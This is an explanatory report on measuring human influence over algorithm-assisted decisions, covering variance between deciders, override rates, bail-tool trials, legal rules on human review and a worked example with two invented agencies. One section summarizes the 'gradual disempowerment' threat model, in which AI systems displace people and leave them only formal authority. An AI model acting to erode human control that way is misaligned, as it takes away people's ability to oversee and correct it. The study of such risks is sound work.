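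Decisions can cluster without a rule. Anderson and colleagues found that prison sentences clustered at 6, 12 and 18 months because people like round numbers. An analyst should therefore check whether the cluster existed before the suspected rule began, and whether it moves when the limit moves. If a cluster shifts from 15% to 12% in the month after a new memo, the shift is hard to explain without a rule.

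Dropping the limit provides a further test. If the limit was holding D, E and F back, their override rates should return towards 18%, 22% and 26%, while those of A, B and C should not change. If everyone starts overriding more, something else has probably changed, such as a new manager who is more forgiving of mistakes. If nobody changes, either the limit was never what held them back or they have since come to agree with the tool.

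The rebound may be slow or partial, because people can stay close to a rule after it stops binding them. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* were nearly 5 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to sentence below the guideline range without a prosecutor's request. She suggests that those who had worked under binding guidelines remained anchored to them. Anchoring can't fully explain the difference, since judges appointed before the guidelines existed were, if anything, less likely to do so. Still, an office that repeals a rule should track new and long-serving staff separately, and for longer than a few months.

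Differences between decision-makers do not always grow back when a mandate is loosened. Law360 reported on a Sentencing Commission study, with data up to 2017, which found that differences between judges grew in most of the cities studied after *Booker* but shrank in Oklahoma City. Sentences there went from about 7% below the guidelines in 2007–11 to about 19% below in 2011–17, so the judges seem to have used their new freedom to move in the same direction.

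## What the fall says about human influence

Oklahoma City's federal judges became more alike in their sentencing while moving further from the sentencing guidelines, so human influence on sentences grew as the judges converged. Human influence here means how much decisions would change if the people involved judged differently or were absent. An analyst has to ask separately whether it matters which person decides a case, whether it matters that a person decides it at all, and whether people shape the rules that the system applies.

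Between-decider variance measures only how much decisions depend on who makes them. If Moreno and Platt would decide every file the same way, an applicant has no reason to care which of them gets hers. She may still have good reason to care that one of them reads it, and to care who set 30% as the risk at which the tool starts to recommend refusal.

### Disagreement and overrides

For yes-or-no decisions, disagreement between people sets a minimum for how often they override the tool. Suppose Moreno would approve an application and Platt would refuse it. The tool recommends one or the other, so one of them must depart from it. Every disagreement therefore involves an override, and the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed their two override rates added together. Averaging over every pair of deciders in an office gives:

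average disagreement between pairs ≤ 2 × average override rate

If pairs disagree on 12% of cases on average, the deciders must override at least 6% of recommendations on average.

The reverse does not hold, because two people can override the same case and agree with each other. For any two deciders,

disagreement = first override rate + second override rate − 2 × share of cases that both override

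Suppose two offices start out alike when they adopt a tool, and each has two caseworkers.

| | At the start, both offices | A year later, first office | A year later, second office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each caseworker's override rate | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Cases that both would override | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| Cases on which they disagree | 20% | 6% | 6% |

Disagreement falls by the same amount in both offices, but the caseworkers in the second still change three times as many of the tool's decisions. If they all overrode the same 15% of cases, disagreement and variance would both be zero, but people would still be changing 15% of decisions. The New York judges who set bail against their tool's advice for people charged with violent felonies may have come fairly close to this, since they seem to have shared a view about serious charges.

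An office can often apply the inequality without asking anyone to decide a file twice. Two people must disagree at least as often as their approval rates differ, so if Moreno and Platt's 6-point gap in the second year isn't due to chance, they override an average of at least 3% of recommendations.

The proof assumes that both people would get the same recommendation. In Virginia, pretrial officers enter the facts about a defendant themselves, so two officers could enter different facts about the same defendant, get opposite recommendations, and disagree even though neither overrode the recommendation they got.

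### What people change and what the tool changes

An override rate shows what share of decisions would change if the office removed its caseworkers and applied every recommendation. It doesn't show whether the caseworkers reached the other decisions on their own or because the recommendation influenced them.

Researchers can measure the tool's effect on people by showing the score in a random half of cases and comparing decisions between the two halves. They can measure what people change by comparing final decisions with the tool's recommendations. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, allows both comparisons.

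The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and covered the first hearing after an arrest, where a judge either requires cash bail or accepts a signed promise to return to court. As *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* explains, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. The staff could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the recommendation even when the judge had never seen it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report these results for 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial:

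| | Tool hidden (943 cases) | Tool shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| No cash bail, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| No cash bail, against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| All departures from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 75% of cases when it was shown and in 70% when it was not, so the 75% figure greatly overstates the tool's influence. The net effect of showing the recommendation was to raise agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The tool may have changed more decisions than that, since some could have moved away from the recommendation. The judge's own effect on the decisions was much larger. Applying every recommendation would have reversed 24.5% of the decisions in the group with the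 tool and raised the share of people facing cash bail from 26% to 35%.

The trial provides no evidence about variance between judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part, although the trial's final report refers to "Commissioners" in the plural. Having a judge clearly mattered, even though which judge a defendant drew could not have mattered if there was only one.

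Judges in a sister trial in Utah, who decided from paper files without a hearing, departed from the same tool far more often, and mostly in the other direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they required cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the tool and 46.1% with it. They released someone against stricter advice in only about 5% of cases either way. If all the Utah judges were equally strict, the variance between them would be tiny, even though having judges decide instead of the tool changed the result in about half of all cases.

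### Whether the judge's changes helped

A large human influence can do harm as easily as good, so it matters whether the Dane County judge's departures were right. As in other bail studies, outcomes are observed selectively, but the lottery solves part of the problem because it gives both halves of the trial, on average, the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released without bail. If the judge releases one more of these people without bail in every 100 cases when shown the tool, one fewer faces bail unnecessarily.

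Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the tool to the judge did not significantly change the judge's error rate, though a modest effect is still possible. A simple comparison of the counts in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* gives about 2 fewer errors per 100 cases with the tool, with a margin of error of about 7.

The evidence against letting the tool decide alone is stronger. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. They conclude that the judge was preferable for anyone who considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is later arrested. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was preferable. They also gave Llama 3, a now-old language model, the same facts the tool used,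 and it was also harsher than the judge.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) cover the whole trial in their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when the tool was available. Yet 28% of all defendants were arrested for a new crime when it was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance. Their best guess is that the tool was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If they are right about bail, whoever controlled the bail decision had little influence on crime.

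The trial may also understate the effect the tool would have if judges saw it in every case. Raji and Liu point out that a judge who sees a score in only half of cases might ignore it to treat everyone consistently. In one of their models, a judge always follows the tool once it is shown in more than a certain share of cases. If that threshold were 60%, a trial that showed the tool in half of cases could find no effect, even though judges would always follow the tool under full adoption. An office with enough caseworkers can check for this by showing some of them the score on a quarter of their files and others the score on three-quarters.

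In Dane County, the prosecution and defence also saw the tool, so part of its effect may have come through their arguments. Still, the small effect fits the conclusion of *Man and machine* that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Who sets the rules

The Dane County judge could reject a recommendation but did not write the rule behind it. That rule combined the scores with local policies, state law and the resources available for supervision. A county council had decided to adopt the tool and test it. The council and the people who wrote the rule influenced every case, although the judge made the decisions.

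The people who set the cutoff can influence more decisions than the caseworkers who handle the files. Suppose 90 of every 1,000 applicants to the benefits office have a risk between 30% and 40%. Raising the cutoff for refusal from 30% to 40% changes 90 recommendations, while caseworkers who override 5% of the 1,000 recommendations change 50 decisions.

A falling override rate can even be a sign that caseworkers have gained influence. If Moreno and her colleagues keep approving applicants just above the 30% cutoff, and the office responds by raising it, the tool will start to recommend approving those applicants. The caseworkers will then override it less often, and probably disagree with each other less, because the office has changed the cutoff to match their decisions.

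To answer the third question, an office needs a dated record of every change to the tool's cutoffs, inputs and target outcome, with the name of whoever proposed it. The record should include proposals that managers turned down. The office can then rerun old files under the old and new rules to see how many recommendations each change affected, and compare that number with the number of overrides. It should also look at whoever enters the facts, since discretion can move to people whose decisions aren't counted, as it did to federal prosecutors.

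### The case for concern

If people stop changing what the tool recommends, their decisions can no longer differ. An office whose staff approve every recommendation without scrutiny will look consistent. A loss of human influence would therefore lower variance, though a fall in variance has other possible causes.

Losing some influence can also lead caseworkers to lose more. If Moreno approves seasonal workers whom the tool recommends refusing and Platt does not, their disagreement gives a supervisor a reason to check whether the tool handles irregular pay incorrectly. If both follow the tool, nothing prompts that check. An appeal is less likely to expose the problem if the reviewer relies on the same score. When the office retrains the tool on the office's past decisions, those records will contain almost no disagreement with the old version. Caseworkers who no longer form their own view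 of a file will also have little to contribute when the office next reviews its cutoffs, so they can lose influence over the rules as well.

Kulveit and colleagues made a much broader argument of this kind in 2025, called "gradual disempowerment". As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarizes it, AI systems may displace people from more and more roles in the economy and culture. As those systems come to depend less on people, people lose the ability to keep them in line with human values. *Who's in Charge?* adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. It does not predict that such teams will win, but if they won because they were faster, important work could drift away from what people alone would have chosen. A benefits office that clears twice as many files with a tool would face the same temptation to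 favor speed, on a smaller scale.

In that future, people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Moreno would still sign every decision. But the paper also says that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose any realistic means of regaining influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. In one future it discusses, AI systems run society and people never challenge them.

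The evidence from courts so far does not suggest that judges defer heavily to such tools. Utah's judges went against their tool in half of all cases, Virginia's judges seem to have paid less attention to their risk score after two years, and federal judges' decisions differed more from one another once their guidelines became advisory. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of the evidence concerns simple scores that often predicted poorly. People may defer far more to a system that is usually right and can give arguments for its recommendations.

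### What the law asks for

Legal standards for human involvement mostly concern whether a person really decides. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators say in their guidance that adding a token human step does not exempt a decision from this rule. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

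Courts have applied the rule strictly in some cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The score could still count as one even if a bank employee signed off on the loan decision.

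California's privacy regulations take a similar approach. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such tools for significant decisions must comply by January 2027. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing but may not treat it as the deciding factor.

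None of these standards sets a minimum override rate or a minimum spread between deciders. An office with no variance could meet them if its staff studied each file and agreed on the merits. Wide variance would not be enough to meet them if half the staff signed whatever the tool recommended, because applicants whose files went to those staff would not have had a real decision from a person. Evidence about time per file, training, access to the original documents and what happened to past overrides is more relevant. To test how heavily its decisions depend on a score, which was the question in the SCHUFA case, an office could randomly display one of two defensible scores and measure how much its decisions change.

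### Evidence the concern still needs

Someone who believes that people have lost influence should first show that overrides fell along with disagreement, and rule out the possibility that they fell because the office changed the tool to suit its staff. Decisions recorded before staff see the recommendation would show whether they still hold different views and give them up after seeing it. If they no longer hold different views, testing them on a sample of files with known answers would show whether they can still recognize the tool's mistakes. The record of proposed rule changes would show whether managers still act on what caseworkers tell them.

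A claim of disempowerment needs more evidence than this, because an office that has handed over its decisions may still be able to take them back. It could test this by working without the tool for a month, if it can do so safely. The staff might manage the full caseload about as accurately as they did before adopting it. Or the office might find that it has cut too many posts, that nobody remembers how to assess a self-employed applicant, or that its contract with the vendor makes switching the tool off too expensive. Researchers would need similar results from the same tests in many institutions to conclude much about society as a whole.

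*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research that Kulveit and colleagues consider most urgent: distinguishing useful assistance from the displacement of human influence, finding the points beyond which that influence is badly compromised, and measuring which remedies work. It warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. In the benefits office, one such point might come when the last caseworker who learned the job without the tool retires, so the first month without the tool should come well before then.

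## A worked diagnosis of two agencies

Alder and Birch are invented agencies that handle reports of neglected elderly people. At each agency, 20 reviewers decide which reports to refer for a home visit. Each reviewer gets 1,000 randomly assigned reports in the year before the agency adopts an AI tool and another 1,000 in the year after. Reviewers refer 40% of reports in both years. Hospital records show which of the reports they did not refer were followed by harm.

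In a third year, each agency hides the scores on a random 20% of cases. At another point, a data fault produces wrong scores on 1,000 cases.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true referral rates, before and after | 9 points, then 4.5 (each ± 0.7) | 9 points, then 4.5 (each ± 0.7) |
| Harm among cases not referred, before | 10% ± 0.5 | 10% ± 0.5 |
| Harm among cases not referred, after | 8% ± 0.5 | 10% ± 0.5 |
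| Overrides in normal use | 12% ± 0.5 | 3% ± 0.2 |
| Overrides when scores are wrong | 30% ± 3 | 3% ± 1 |
| Harm when scores are hidden | 8% ± 1.1 | 12% ± 1.3 |
| Standard deviation when scores are hidden | 4.5 points (2 to 6) | 9 points (7 to 10) |

The margins are approximate 95% margins. Variance between reviewers fell by 75% at both agencies, from 81 squared points to about 20.

### Is the fall real?

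This diagnosis assumes that each agency kept the same 20 people throughout and that the lottery never lapsed. Many real agencies would not meet these assumptions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a child-welfare hotline where different kinds of calls come in at different times, so the calls a worker gets depend on their shift. An analyst there would have to compare workers within shifts. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes tests of the conditions that such comparisons need.

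With 1,000 cases per reviewer, chance adds only about 2.4 squared percentage points to the raw variance in each year, and the figures in the table already exclude it. The base rate did not change, so using percentage points rather than log-odds makes little difference.

The margin of 0.7 points applies only to these 20 people. To predict how the tool would affect a different staff, Alder has to treat the 20 as a sample of possible reviewers. By the standard-error formula that Walters gives, the variance is then 81 ± 52 before adoption and 20 ± 14 after. The sample is large enough to show what happened in this office, but it allows only a rough prediction for another.

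Reviewers whose rates have moved closer together can still disagree on individual cases. Two reviewers can disagree on a case only if at least one of them overrides the AI, so two Birch reviewers disagree on at most 6% of cases on average. At Alder the limit is 24%, so the agency needs to have a second reviewer read a sample of files before it can say much about agreement.

### Did decisions improve?

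Harm at Alder fell by 2 points, with a margin of 0.7. The referral rate stayed at 40%, so this is close to a same-rate comparison for the agency as a whole. Harm at Birch changed by zero points, with a margin of 0.8, so better accuracy can't be the whole explanation there unless the cases became riskier.

Some of Alder's gain could have come from reviewers moving towards a common threshold without judging any case better. Suppose ten reviewers went from referring 49% of their cases to 44.5%, and the other ten from 31% to 35.5%, which matches the fall in spread. The first ten would have dropped 450 referrals and the other ten would have added 450. Harm fell from 1,200 cases to 960. For this shift to explain the whole fall, the added referrals would have to include 240 more harmful cases than the dropped ones, a difference in risk of 53 percentage points. Reviewers would have to be extremely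 good at ranking borderline cases to produce that difference.

Alder can also look at reviewers whose own referral rate barely moved. If six of them show the same fall from 10% to 8%, the margin is about 1.3 points, and a change in threshold can't explain the fall.

If fewer elderly people were in danger in the second year, harm would have fallen even without the tool. To check for this, Alder should run the tool on the first year's files and compare the average risk in the two years, although this won't catch changes in risk that the tool doesn't measure.

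### What happened when the scores were wrong?

Alder's reviewers overrode 30% of recommendations during the fault, up from 12%, so they were evidently looking at something besides the score. Whether 30% is good depends on how many recommendations the fault reversed. If it reversed 400 of the 1,000, the reviewers accepted at least 100 bad recommendations.

The analyst should also check that the extra overrides were made in the right cases. In one of the models that Raji and Liu propose, people who see a tool make mistakes become less responsive to its later advice, whether or not that advice is good. Alder's reviewers might have begun to reject everything. For the same reason, it would be unwise to start hiding scores in the weeks after a fault.

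Workers can catch errors in a score. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when the displayed score for a highest-risk report was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated about as often as when the software correctly flagged such a report. Those workers could still open the original records. Before an agency blames its own reviewers for missing an error, it should find out whether they could open the records too.

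Birch's reviewers overrode 3% of recommendations both when the scores were right and when they were wrong. As the earlier table of predictions suggests, anchoring, deskilling, fear of blame or a rule could explain this. It does show that, under present conditions, Birch can't rely on its reviewers to catch a faulty tool.

### What happened without the scores?

Harm at Alder stayed at 8% when the scores were hidden, with a margin of error of 1.2 points on the difference. If the reviewers had only been relying on the information in the scores, harm should have risen back towards 10%. They seem instead to have learned something they could apply without the scores.

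At Birch the old spread came back, and harm rose to 12%. That is 2 points above its level both with scores and before the tool, with a margin of about 1.4 points for each difference. The return of the spread is good evidence that the tool, or a rule attached to it, had been keeping reviewers' decisions similar.

The extra harm is harder to explain. Deskilling is the obvious explanation, but reviewers may instead have tried less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* includes a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 people. Participants who lost their AI assistant then skipped more problems and solved only 76%, compared with 89% for people who had never had one. Birch could look for reduced effort by checking how long reviewers spent on the files without scores.

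It should also look at a second measure of harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that in the Polish colonoscopy study, neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which fits poorly with a real loss of skill.

A safer caseload at Alder could be mistaken for learning, and a riskier one at Birch could be mistaken for deskilling, even though the tool would be preventing harm there. Because everyone got the tool at once, neither agency can compare its reviewers with people who never had it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) uses that comparison to define an effect on skill.

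In their proposed trial, some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. Their illustration uses 20 decision-makers over five periods, so the design can work on a small scale. Like Raji and Liu, they warn that hiding the tool case by case can bias the estimate of its full effect. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

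### Why 2% would have been too few

Birch's managers might have preferred to hide the scores on only 2% of cases, or 400. Reviewers would leave about 240 of those unreferred. The finding would then rest on a difference of five people, because a 12% harm rate means 29 people harmed and a 10% rate means 24.

The usual method for comparing two percentages, set out in Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas*, gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of error of 4.1 points. Harm without the scores could therefore be anywhere from about 2 points lower to 6 points higher. With 20% of cases, the margin is 1.4 points. Even then, Birch had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

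The estimate of the spread would be even worse. With 20 hidden-score cases per reviewer, chance alone contributes 120 squared points of variance. If the true standard deviation had stayed at 4.5 points, the raw standard deviation would be about 12. An analyst who forgot to subtract the variance due to chance would conclude that the spread had risen again and passed its old level.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studies the same error in comparisons of how well models perform for different social groups. It also warns against the usual bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, because resampling adds more chance variation that needs its own correction.

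### Looking for a rule

Birch's constant 3% override rate looks like the result of a cap, but it can't be a simple 3% limit on each reviewer. Under that limit, every reviewer's referral rate would be within 3 points of the tool's own rate, and the standard deviation could not exceed 3 points, but it is 4.5.

A few people must therefore be doing most of the overriding. For example, eight reviewers might each override about 7% of recommendations, four always to add a referral and four always to remove one, while the other twelve override almost nothing. Birch should ask what those twelve have in common. They may share a supervisor who rejects overrides, or be on probation with an agreement target in their appraisals. An agency-wide agreement target would also fit the figures.

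The appraisal forms, the supervisors' instructions and the log of rejected override requests would settle this. An official description of the reviewer's role isn't enough. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that when a UnitedHealthcare committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" in 2021, the committee was told that a doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. UnitedHealth also denies that naviHealth's algorithm decides coverage, yet naviHealth's target for staying close to the algorithm's predictions tightened from 3% in 2022 to 1% in 2023, according to an article on the AI Incident Database.

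Outsiders may face opposition when they seek documents like these. In a February 2026 filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), UnitedHealth argued that material on the algorithm's design was neither relevant nor proportional to the claims.

If Birch has no such rule, a confidential survey should come next. Suppose it covers 400 recent files, and reviewers say they would privately have departed from the tool in 12% of them, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the gap between that 12% and the 3% they filed would then point to fear of blame. If their private answers match what they filed, anchoring is the better explanation, perhaps along with deskilling. Birch could also have both a rule and deskilling, since reviewers who can't change the result have little reason to keep reading files carefully.

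Alder also needs a search of its documents for a referral target. Its reviewers probably did get better, but that may not be why their referral rates converged. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that Allegheny County's investigation rate held steady because the county investigates as many reports as it has the resources for. If Alder's managers told everyone to refer about 40% of cases for a similar reason, the spread between reviewers would narrow and stay narrow even with the scores hidden. A memo setting such a target would settle why the rates converged. Alder's reviewers may also still anchor on the scores to some extent, since they could have missed many of the wrong ones.

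### What each agency could report

A defensible finding for Alder, assuming the search turns up no referral target, would be:

The spread between 20 reviewers' referral rates halved on comparable caseloads. Harm among cases they did not refer fell by 2 points (± 0.7) at the same referral rate. Reviewers overrode the tool more often when its scores were wrong, and they did as well without it as with it. They probably learned to judge cases better, which probably helped narrow the spread. Every reviewer had the tool, so there was no comparison group, and a safer caseload could account for some or all of the fall in harm.

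For Birch, before anyone has seen the documents or run the survey:

The spread between 20 reviewers' referral rates halved because reviewers followed the tool, even when its scores were wrong. Harm did not change detectably (± 0.8 points). Without the scores, the old spread returned and harm was 2 points (± 1.4) higher than before adoption, perhaps because reviewers had lost skill, made less effort or received riskier cases. The evidence does not show whether they had followed the tool because they trusted it, feared blame or were obeying a rule.

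Birch could say, "Our reviewers' referral rates now differ half as much. We have not detected a change in harm, but reviewers did not catch the tool's errors when it failed." It would be misleading to say, "AI has made our decisions 75% more consistent with no loss of safety." The 75% refers to variance, and the typical gap between two reviewers fell by only half. "No loss of safety" is too strong because the margin allows for about 90 more people harmed each year, and it ignores what happened during the fault.

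Anyone who reports a fall in variance should publish at least:

- how the agency assigned cases, how many each reviewer decided, and who joined or left
- the referral rate and the spread in each period, corrected for chance, with margins
- harm in each period at the same referral rate, for each reviewer as well as overall
- each reviewer's override rate, including rejected attempts, with wrong scores counted separately
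- harm and spread on cases with hidden scores, and the number of those cases
- every rule, target and approval step that applied to reviewers, with its dates.
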